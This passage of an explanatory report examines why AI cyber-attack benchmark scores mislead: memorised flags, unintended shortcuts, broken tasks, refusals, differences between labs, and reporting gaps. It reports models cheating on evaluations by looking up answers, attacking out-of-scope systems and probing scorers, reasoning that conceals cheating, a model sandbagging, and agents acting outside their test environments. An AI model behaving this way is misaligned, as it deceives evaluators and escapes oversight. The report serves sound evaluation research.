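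In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without an instruction to use no prior knowledge of the task and rely only on the agent's own reasoning. With the instruction, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop could overstate the effect of contamination, because the instruction may have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security knowledge. It could also understate the effect, because a model may not be able to ignore a solution it remembers.

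In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of six recent models on 240 CTF tasks for direct evidence of memorized flags. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, not in the output of a command. Human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered only 9, so these models seem to have rarely recited a flag from memory. But a model could also carry out a method it remembered from a published solution, and the log would look the same as that of an original attack.

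### Shortcuts and unintended routes

An agent can also get credit without doing what the task was meant to test. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to use a particular documented flaw to cause a specific effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. CAISI found that several models caused the effect in another way, for example by overloading the server. They got credit because the scorer checked only the effect.

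Whether this makes the score too high depends on what the evaluators want to measure. Overloading the server is a valid success if they are testing whether a model can take a server offline, but not if they are testing whether it can exploit that particular flaw.

An agent can pass a task in CyberGym, a benchmark based on 1,507 known software flaws, by triggering the wrong flaw. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version, which may also contain fixes for other flaws. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) report that GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when they also required evidence that it had triggered the intended flaw. A language model made many of the judgements about which flaw was triggered, and Ding and Wu say the results still need independent validation.

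Milner and colleagues applied a similar standard to CTF tasks, counting only flags that agents obtained after a demonstrated exploit. Between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags qualified, depending on the benchmark. Rescoring lowered every model's result by 17.4–22.6% and changed their ranking.

Not all the excluded flags are evidence of cheating, since they include the 115 that agents worked out in their reasoning, about 11% of the 1,056 recovered. Some tasks may also let an agent read the flag legitimately without exploiting anything. The lower scores are therefore weaker evidence that the models cheat than that these benchmarks often test something other than exploitation.

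### How often models try to cheat

AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. The definition doesn't require any intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often five models attempted this in cyber tests. None of the prompts asked them to cheat. An automated reviewer, which was itself a language model, read the full record of each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results:

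| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the automated reviewer may have missed some attempts. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems that weren't part of the task and probing the evaluation software for answers. The differences are too small to rank the models. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 is 11.3% to 17.5%, so chance could explain why its rate is higher than those of the other two OpenAI models.

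The figures also don't show how much cheating raises scores, because attempts to cheat can fail. On Cybench, CAISI found that agents often tried to guess the flag but never succeeded. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its reviewers could have missed some.

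Cheating may also be more common on the hard tasks that distinguish the best models from one another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks with planted loopholes, agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks. A modest overall rate of cheating could therefore have a large effect on how the best models rank. Most models cheated less when the prompt gave them more information about the loophole, which suggests that the rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

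### Three ways to count a cheating attempt

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR faced this decision when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
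| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To see why the rules differ, suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in *h* and cheats in *c*. The three success rates are:

cheating as failure: h/n
cheating discarded: h/(n − c)
cheating as success: (h + c)/n

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. The 30% rate is right if the agent could not have solved the task honestly in any of the four, and the 70% rate is right if it could have done so in all of them. Discarding the four assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as in the other six.

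If the agent cheated in every attempt at a task, discarding those attempts also leaves no data for that task. METR lost several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. It normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three results a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

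METR's tasks involve software work, so the estimates don't directly measure network attack capability, but the scoring problem is the same. If evaluators publish the number of cheating attempts for each task, readers can calculate all three scores.

### Broken tasks and missing tools

Some tasks are impossible to solve as supplied, which matters most when models approach the top of a benchmark. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excluded nine of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF. Seven required servers, several of which were no longer running, and two used images that a text-only agent couldn't read. If none of the nine can be solved, a perfect agent scores 91%, and an agent that scores 88% has failed only three solvable tasks rather than twelve.

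Evaluators also disagree about which tasks are broken. Lee and colleagues found that 26 tasks in their copy of NYU CTF Bench needed changes because of missing files, faulty set-ups or incorrect classification, and kept 180 for their tests. *CyberEvolver* (2026) removed only the eight tasks that wouldn't start reliably and kept 192. This check is less strict, because a task that starts can still lack something an agent needs to solve it.

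A scorer can also reject a correct answer. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 CyberGym tasks (22.4%). In 217 tasks, the repaired program appeared to retain at least part of the intended flaw. An input that triggers the flaw may then crash both the original and repaired programs and count as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tests that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scorer in *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, can make similar mistakes. Its researchers therefore reviewed every run in which the agent had reached the stated goal but the scorer had marked a failure.

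When a tool fails, it is harder to tell whether the agent or its environment is at fault. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and that adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates faults in the environment, such as missing programs and lost connections, from mistakes by the agent, such as bad syntax. The evaluator is responsible for a missing program, but repeated misuse of a working program shows a real weakness in the agent, at least in that harness.

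### Refusals and agents that stop early

Refusals can reduce a score even when every task works. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models on 71 CTF tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its runs. It often repeated its refusal through the flag-submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 runs. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether this model could solve the tasks it had refused.

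The number of refusals puts limits on the missing result. If a model succeeds in a share *s* of all runs and refuses in a share *r*, its success rate without refusals would lie between

s and s + r

provided that removing the refusals doesn't change the other runs. A model that succeeds in 40% of runs and refuses in 30% could therefore have a success rate anywhere from 40% to 70%. If it would do as well on the refused runs as on the others, the rate would be 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 57%. But models may refuse some kinds of task more than others, so this estimate could be wrong in either direction.

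Refusals also make it hard to compare results from different evaluators. Safeguards kept Singer and colleagues from testing some OpenAI models on MHBench. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can test models with the developers' cyber filters switched off because it is a trusted testing partner. If a model did well in AISI's tests and badly in a university's, the filters alone could explain the difference.

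Evaluators who leave the filters on can make their scores easier to interpret by reporting refusals. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results, counts refusals by a provider as failures but also reports how many there were, so readers can see when a low score may be due to safeguards.

Some agents stop working without refusing. In AISI's transcripts, several older models stopped after declaring a task impossible, asking the user for help or summarising their progress. The newest model from each developer rarely did this. AISI suggests that different prompts might have kept the older models working, in which case their scores understated what they could do.

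*Permission Denied* uses run length to separate early stopping from other failures. It classifies a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time budget, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs for its task, and as a wrong solution otherwise. This method is easy to automate, but it can misclassify a quick wrong answer as an early stop.

An early obstacle can hide how well an agent would handle later steps, so *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) checks whether security agents reach the point where they could use the skill being tested.

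A model might fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether a model was sandbagging or lacked the ability.

### What solvability checks and transcript reviews can find

Evaluators can detect these errors in two main ways. They can check whether the task is solvable before any model attempts it, and Inspect Cyber can run this check automatically. After an attempt, they can review the transcript to see what the model did.

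| Problem | Effect on score | Solvability check | Transcript review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag found online or in a leaked file | Too high | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| Solution remembered from training | Too high | Misses it | Finds it only if the model reveals it |
| Unintended shortcut | Too high | Misses it | Finds it more reliably if the reviewer knows the intended solution |
| Task with no working solution | Too low | Finds it | May find signs of it, such as repeated errors |
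| Program missing from the attacker's machine | Too low | Finds it only if the known solution uses the program | Usually finds it if the agent tries to use the program |
| Refusal or early stop | Too low | Misses it | Usually finds it |

A broken task can make a model's score too low because the task can't be solved, or too high because the model may cheat when it can't solve the task honestly. In one AISI evaluation, a model made particularly persistent attempts to cheat on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Checking beforehand that the task could be solved would have prevented the unfair failure and removed one likely reason for the cheating.

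Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, since a single one can run to more than 10,000 words. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives several language models each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewing model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked the cases of successful cheating. This guards against false positives but doesn't recover cases that all the reviewing models missed.

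Milner and colleagues tried a simpler method, identifying unsupported flags from keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 29.0% of unsupported flags but also 28.2% of those backed by an exploit, so it was almost useless. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and a shortcut in another, so a reviewer has to know what came before it.

Asking the model about its cheating doesn't work reliably either. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. Their written reasoning was also an incomplete guide, so reviewers need to see the actions themselves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

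Clear rules make a review easier and fairer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompt had not forbidden models to look up flags. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict in one respect, because it seemed to forbid agents from downloading a program's public source code, which human researchers commonly do. A model that obeyed this rule could score lower than one that ignored it. CAISI now permits the download, requires agents to use the specified flaw and warns them that reaching the goal another way will count as a failure.

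### Internet access and containment

Internet access can make a test more realistic, since a human attacker would normally have it. CAISI found that agents mostly used it to install software, but also to consult documentation and, in cryptography tasks, to look up the factors of large numbers. However, an agent with internet access can also find a published solution or reach systems outside the test.

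During AISI evaluations in 2026, some agents took unauthorised actions outside the test environment. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access. It is also introducing finer network controls, monitoring during runs, and further checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

As a compromise, CAISI allows agents in cyber tests to install packages and visit a list of approved websites. This blocks most searches for solutions but may not block all. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent installed a public software package that contained every flag in NYU CTF Bench. An evaluator could close this gap by offering only a fixed local collection of packages, but this would exclude tools that a real attacker could install.

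Evaluators could measure how much internet access changes the score by running the same tasks with and without it. The difference would include both legitimate help and copied answers, so they would have to read the transcripts of tasks solved only with access to separate the two.

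## Why are results from different laboratories hard to compare, and what would make them reproducible?

Even a carefully checked score is hard to compare with one from another laboratory, because each group chooses its own test network, harness, budget and scoring rule, and often publishes only some of these choices. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues complain that every cybersecurity benchmark has its own methods, environments and metrics, which makes it difficult to compare models or track progress. How much this matters depends on how a reader wants to use the score.

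### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

To repeat a run, another group uses the same model snapshot, network, harness, tools, prompt, limits and scorer. If the new result differs by more than chance would explain, something both groups believed to be fixed has changed.

Results from identical set-ups can differ considerably by chance. Suppose a model completes a range in 30% of attempts, and one laboratory sees three completions in ten. If another laboratory makes ten attempts with an identical set-up, it has only a 27% chance of seeing exactly three completions, and a 15% chance of seeing one or none. A different completion rate is therefore not enough to show a problem, and judging whether a repeat agrees with the original requires a statistical comparison of the two sets of trials.

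Another group can reproduce a finding with its own materials, as long as it tests the same claim and the claim is precise enough for both groups to test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's results on its own software engineering tasks, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Claude Mythos Preview included. AISI's estimate from its cyber tasks ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time, so the two sets of tasks give fairly similar results.

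This makes it less likely that the fast pace is an accident of one task suite. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because they cover similar models and AISI calculated both. They are also weak evidence on whether either organisation's time horizons are right in absolute terms. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so an hour-long task in its suite may not be as difficult as one in METR's. The finding also depends on when the estimate was made, since AISI's own estimate of the doubling time in November 2025 was 8 months.

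Most readers want to compare models tested by different bodies, but published results rarely allow it. Everything except the model has to match, or readers need some way to estimate the effect of whatever differs. AISI's ranges allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while MHBench has a 75-minute limit. The ten-network version of MHBench has no Windows machines, while AISI's Zero Energy consists largely of Windows systems. If one model succeeded in half its attempts on MHBench and another did so on Zero Energy, these results would not show which was the better attacker.

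### Two headlines about Incalmo

Published results for Incalmo, the layer that turns a model's high-level tasks into commands, differ widely. Anthropic's summary of the research reports that models with Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 test networks and partly compromised 4 others. The latest version of *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports success on 37 of 40. A reader who saw only "5 of 10" and "37 of 40" might conclude that success had risen from 50% to 93%.

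| | Result in Anthropic's summary | Result in the latest paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models counted | Any of six | Claude Sonnet 4 only |
| Networks | 10, designed by hand | 10 designed by hand and 30 generated |
| Trials per network | 5 for each model, 30 in total | 5 |
| At least one goal reached | 9 of 10 | 37 of 40 |
| Every goal reached | 5 of 10, within a single trial | 9 of 40, with all trials combined |

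Most of the apparent rise comes from the scoring rule. The figures barely differ, at 90% and 93%, if a network counts as a success once the agent reaches one goal. If the agent has to reach every goal, they are 50% and 23%, and Incalmo seems to have got worse.

The number of models explains part of that fall. The earlier result counts a network if any of six models succeeded in any of five trials, so each network had 30 chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4 had five. An agent that reaches every goal in 5% of trials would do so at least once in 30 trials with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, but only about 23% of the time in five trials. The six models had different success rates, so this is only an illustration, but the results for a single model point the same way. According to Singer and colleagues, GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in two of the original ten networks, or 20%, which is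 close to Sonnet 4's 23%. (The paper's count of this model's partial successes contains an error, so its count of full successes may not be reliable either.)

The rule for full success also changed. In the earlier experiments, a model had to reach every goal in one trial, while the later figure combines the assets captured across all five trials. The later rule is more lenient, so the change cannot explain the fall.

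The effect of the new networks is harder to work out. The generated networks have goals on 30% of their internal hosts, or roughly 2 to 14 goals each, whereas the Equifax-inspired network has 48. An agent should find it easier to reach every goal when there are fewer, unless the routes are harder. Singer and colleagues could separate the effects of model and network by running one model on both sets of networks and reporting each set under both rules.

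The fairest comparison between the two papers uses results for one model from each, with five trials of up to 75 minutes per network, rather than the headline results. In the earlier experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached at least one goal in all five trials on 5 of 10 networks. Sonnet 4 later did so on 28 of 40. The rise from 50% to 70% suggests that the later system was more reliable, but the networks differ, and ten are too few to rule out chance.

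The best result without Incalmo also improved between versions of the paper. At first it was one file copied from a chain-shaped network, and in a later version Claude Sonnet 3.7 copied 11 of that network's 25 files. The researchers wrote then that they did not expect incremental model updates to change the results fundamentally, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded on some of the networks with standard tools.

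The descriptions of the networks changed too. An earlier version describes the pipeline network as two office networks and one industrial network, while the latest describes three office networks, one of which manages the industrial equipment. The old and new results are comparable if Singer and colleagues only reworded the description, but may not be if they rebuilt the network. A version number for each network would let readers tell which happened.

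"The Incalmo results" is therefore ambiguous without a version number. For example, the "Incalmo cyber ranges" in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* could be either the set of 10 networks or the set of 40.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers can allow for differences between tests only if they know about them. The next table compares what three accounts of network tests disclose, one each from a developer, an academic team and a government body. The government account, a post by AISI, covers one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

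| | Anthropic's summary of Incalmo | Singer and colleagues | AISI on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts, two of them based on real attacks | Description of each hand-designed network and the rules for generating the others | Two private ranges, described in outline |
| Harness | Incalmo, compared with no Incalmo | Incalmo and several alternatives, with prompts | Described only as simple, and only for the shorter tasks |
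| Budget | Not stated | 75 minutes per trial | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Trials | Not stated | Five per network | Ten for each reported result |
| Filters | Not stated | A safeguard prevented tests of some OpenAI models | Not stated |
| Checkpoint | Model names only | Model names | A "newer" checkpoint of Mythos Preview, none specified for GPT-5.5 |

Anthropic and AISI both refer readers to longer papers, so the gaps in their posts are not evidence that they are hiding anything. But journalists and officials often read only the short version. Someone who relied on Anthropic's summary could not tell that the result of 5 in 10 combines 30 trials on each network.

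The checkpoint matters most when readers compare the two models in AISI's post. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" comes entirely from its later checkpoint, since its first checkpoint completed the range no more often than GPT-5.5 did. If OpenAI had supplied a later checkpoint of GPT-5.5, it might also have completed the range more often.

Before a model is released, a government institute, an outside company and the developer may each test a different checkpoint of what eventually goes on sale under one name. Their results could then disagree even if they all used the same range and harness. Reporting a snapshot identifier or a date with each result would let readers see that the checkpoints differed.

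### Parts that change after publication

Publishing every detail of a test does not guarantee that others can repeat it a year later. Many of the strongest models run only on servers belonging to the developer or its partners, and the developer can update the model or its filters, or stop offering the model. If Gemini 1.5 Pro became unavailable, for instance, an outside group could rebuild the networks from the Incalmo experiments but could not repeat that model's attacks on them.

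Singer and colleagues acknowledge that relying on closed models makes their work harder to reproduce, and they expect open-weight models to replace closed ones as open-weight models improve. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a laboratory can store a copy that no developer can alter or withdraw. But when Singer and colleagues tried Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model, neither could follow instructions well enough to write commands in the required format.

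Open-weight models have since become much better. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Evaluators who need a result that others can repeat can therefore use an open-weight model that is only about half a year behind closed ones. They would still have to record how they ran the model, because the software used to run it can affect its output.

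Tools change as well. The update to Kali Linux made many of AISI's evaluations unsolvable, a problem that a laboratory can prevent by storing the attacker's entire machine. Changes in the data that tools rely on are easier to overlook. Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a host with a catalogue of known flaws, and other programs draw on collections of working exploits. These catalogues and collections keep growing even when the program's version number stays the same.

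A test network can become easier to attack as it ages, because its software stays the same while researchers keep finding flaws in it. A scanner with current data may report weaknesses that nobody knew about when the network was built, and some of these may open routes that the builder never planned. MHBench includes flaws catalogued in 2017 and 2021, and newer models have also had more opportunity to encounter them in their training data.

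Updates can affect the measurement too. To track how far agents got in the shell harness, Singer and colleagues searched the output of the agents' commands for keywords from a reference solution, such as a flaw's catalogue number. If a new version of the scanner reported the flaw differently, the search could miss it, and the agent would seem to have made less progress than it did.

AISI deliberately keeps the limit on its shorter tasks fixed at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. The limit has also become necessary because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure new models, so AISI is building harder ranges.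 Running a few older models on the new ranges would connect the two sets of results.

### Private and open ranges

AISI keeps its ranges private to limit contamination, so outsiders cannot check whether every step works, whether there are unintended shortcuts, or how the scorer treats unusual routes. They have to rely on AISI to find and report its own mistakes, as it did with the router fault in Zero Energy.

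Anyone with the materials can rebuild an open range such as MHBench and look for errors. Singer and colleagues spent about $3,000 in total on model use, so a university group could afford to repeat much of the work. But if the published benchmark ends up in training data, a high score on MHBench in 2027 will be harder to interpret than the same score in 2025.

Evaluators could publish the generator, the scorer and a set of example networks, then run the test on new networks from the same generator and release those after a year. Outsiders could check the method immediately and the test networks once they are released. This approach suits generated networks better than hand-built ones such as "The Last Ones", which take experts a long time to replace.

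Another option is to let a second institution inspect a private range, as AISI did with the security design of Zero Energy. Such a review can find mistakes without exposing the solution to everyone, although the public still has to trust the reviewers.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop an agent from identifying who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that recognises a government evaluator might behave differently than it would at a university. The experiment doesn't show that such recognition changes scores, but it gives laboratories a reason to record what their environments reveal.

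### When developers score their own systems

CAIBench combines many existing tests in one framework to make results comparable. It has five categories: CTF puzzles, contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time, cyber ranges, knowledge questions and privacy tests. Tasks are divided into five levels of difficulty, from beginner to elite specialist. The practical tests run in containers, so a laboratory can run many in parallel under the same conditions.

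A common framework removes some differences between tests, but two versions of a benchmark with the same name can still contain different tasks. CAIBench includes 38 of Cybench's original 40 tasks, and Anthropic ran 35. CAIBench also uses only 29 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks. Two laboratories could therefore each report 90% on "Cybench" after testing different sets of tasks. Leaving out broken tasks makes the score more accurate, but leaving out tasks that were merely hard or expensive to run makes it too high.

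A combined score would also need careful weighting. Almost all of CAIBench's more than 10,000 items are questions, and its four sets of CTF puzzles contain only 117 tasks in total. If every item counted equally, the puzzles would make up about 1% of a model's score. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success rates of about 70% on the knowledge tests, 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests and 22% on robotic targets. They conclude that security knowledge does not guarantee practical ability. That is plausible, but we can't tell from these percentages alone how large the gap is, because easier robotic targets or harder questions would have narrowed it.

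CAIBench labels some of its scores "pass₂₀₀@1". The subscript 200 is not part of the usual pass@k notation, so readers have to look up its meaning before comparing the score with another group's pass@1. If it were a limit of 200 turns, for example, the score could be lower than a pass@1 with no such limit. Readers who took it to mean 200 attempts would greatly underestimate the result. A label that includes the limit is useful only if it also names the unit.

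Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench, also develops the CAI harness and its own language models. A company that designs a test, runs it and enters its own system can influence the result at each stage without dishonesty. Its engineers know their own harness best, so they may notice and fix its faults while leaving a rival's in place. They may also include tasks that they used during development. One of CAIBench's puzzle sets, "Base", contains 23 tasks from the company's earlier research on CAI, so good results there are weak evidence that CAI would do well on unfamiliar tasks.

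Alias Robotics is not unusual in this. Keane Lucas, one of the main researchers behind Incalmo, works at Anthropic, and the result of 37 in 40 comes from an Anthropic model. Singer and colleagues reduced the problem by testing models from three developers. They also documented how they ran PentestGPT, which needs a person to enter its commands. The operator carried out only specific commands. If PentestGPT gave none, the operator asked for one once, then ended the trial if it still gave none. Without such a rule, the operator's skill could have changed the score.

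The most convincing remedy is for someone outside the company to run the test. If that isn't possible, the company can use tasks its engineers have never seen, give every rival the same budget and let each rival's developer check the set-up. It can also publish the logs, so readers can see whether a rival system failed at the task or never started properly.

### Joint tests by government institutes

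Government institutes have tried to develop common practice by running tests together. The UK and US agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and that November and December they published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The larger International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also organised joint exercises. AISI announced the third in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the UK led the cyber tests.

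Seah and colleagues published the methods and results of that exercise. They found that removing one tool raised one model's token use far more than the other's. If one laboratory's attacker machine had that tool and another's didn't, their token counts would not be comparable, and a correction based on one model would be badly wrong for the other.

The exercise is more useful as a study of methods than as a result that others can repeat. Its cyber tests used two unnamed models, so outside groups cannot do the simplest check, which is to run the same models and compare the figures. Anonymity may, however, make it easier for institutes to discuss methods without seeming to rank companies.

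In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They concluded that its cyber capability trails that of the leading closed US models. Since anyone can store a copy of Kimi K3, other laboratories can test the same model for years. Two institutes working together can also catch each other's mistakes, but their joint assessment is still a single piece of evidence. If both use the same tasks or harness, they will share any fault in them, and only separate tests could reveal it.

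This assessment is compatible with the results of *RangeFactory*, where Kimi-K3 came first and completed more than twice as many ranges as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. *RangeFactory* tested only four models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol or any version of Claude, so Kimi-K3 could be the best of the four and still trail the leaders. *RangeFactory* also counted refusals as failures and ran Kimi-K3 at a different temperature from the other three. Reporting only the ranking would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

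Laboratories could make such comparisons easier by testing one shared reference model alongside their own selection. Suppose laboratory A tests model X, laboratory B tests model Y, and both test the reference model R. Then an adjusted gap between X and Y is

[S_A(X) − S_A(R)] − [S_B(Y) − S_B(R)]

where S_A and S_B are the scores at the two laboratories. As an invented example, suppose X scores 60% at laboratory A, where R scores 40%, and Y scores 50% at laboratory B, where R scores only 20%. X has the higher score, but Y beat the reference by 30 points and X by only 20. Laboratory B's test was probably harder, and Y may well be the stronger model.

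The adjustment works only if moving from one laboratory to the other changes every model's score by the same number of points. Often it doesn't. On Cybench, for example, a fuller terminal helped one model and hurt another. The adjustment also fails when R scores close to 0% or 100%. Using several reference models of different strengths would help with both problems. Open-weight models are suitable because they stay available and do not change, and since an attempt in *RangeFactory* takes about an hour, testing one more model is practical.

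The institutes have not yet settled on a common standard. According to AISI, the network published a summary of agreed points and open questions in February 2026 and met in Seoul in July to continue working out best practice.

### A reporting checklist

Laboratories can publish the details readers need without waiting for a standard. Publishing each item below would have prevented or exposed a problem in the evidence on network attacks.

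| What to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The version of the benchmark and a list of the tasks used | "Cybench" has meant 40, 38 or 35 tasks, and MHBench grew from 10 networks to 40 |
| The model's snapshot, the test date and the company that served it | Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 completions in ten attempts between checkpoints |
| The harness and a stored copy of the attacker's machine, including its vulnerability data | An update to Kali Linux made many of AISI's evaluations unsolvable |
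| The limit on each attempt and how much of it agents used | GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes of a two-hour limit, so many of its failures may reflect a lack of time |
| Which safeguards were on, and the number of refusals | *AgentCyberRange* excluded refusals and *RangeFactory* counted them as failures |
| The number of trials, and how the score combines trials and models | Incalmo's full successes fell from 5 in 10 to 9 in 40 partly because the first figure pooled six models |
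| Solvability checks, known faults and discarded runs | A faulty router setting gave models an unintended advantage in Zero Energy |
| How the evaluators looked for cheating and scored it | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on the rule |
| The score of at least one open-weight reference model | Readers cannot tell whether a low score at another laboratory comes from a weaker model or a harder test |
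| Who built the test, the harness and the model | Alias Robotics tested its own harness on tasks it had used in earlier research |
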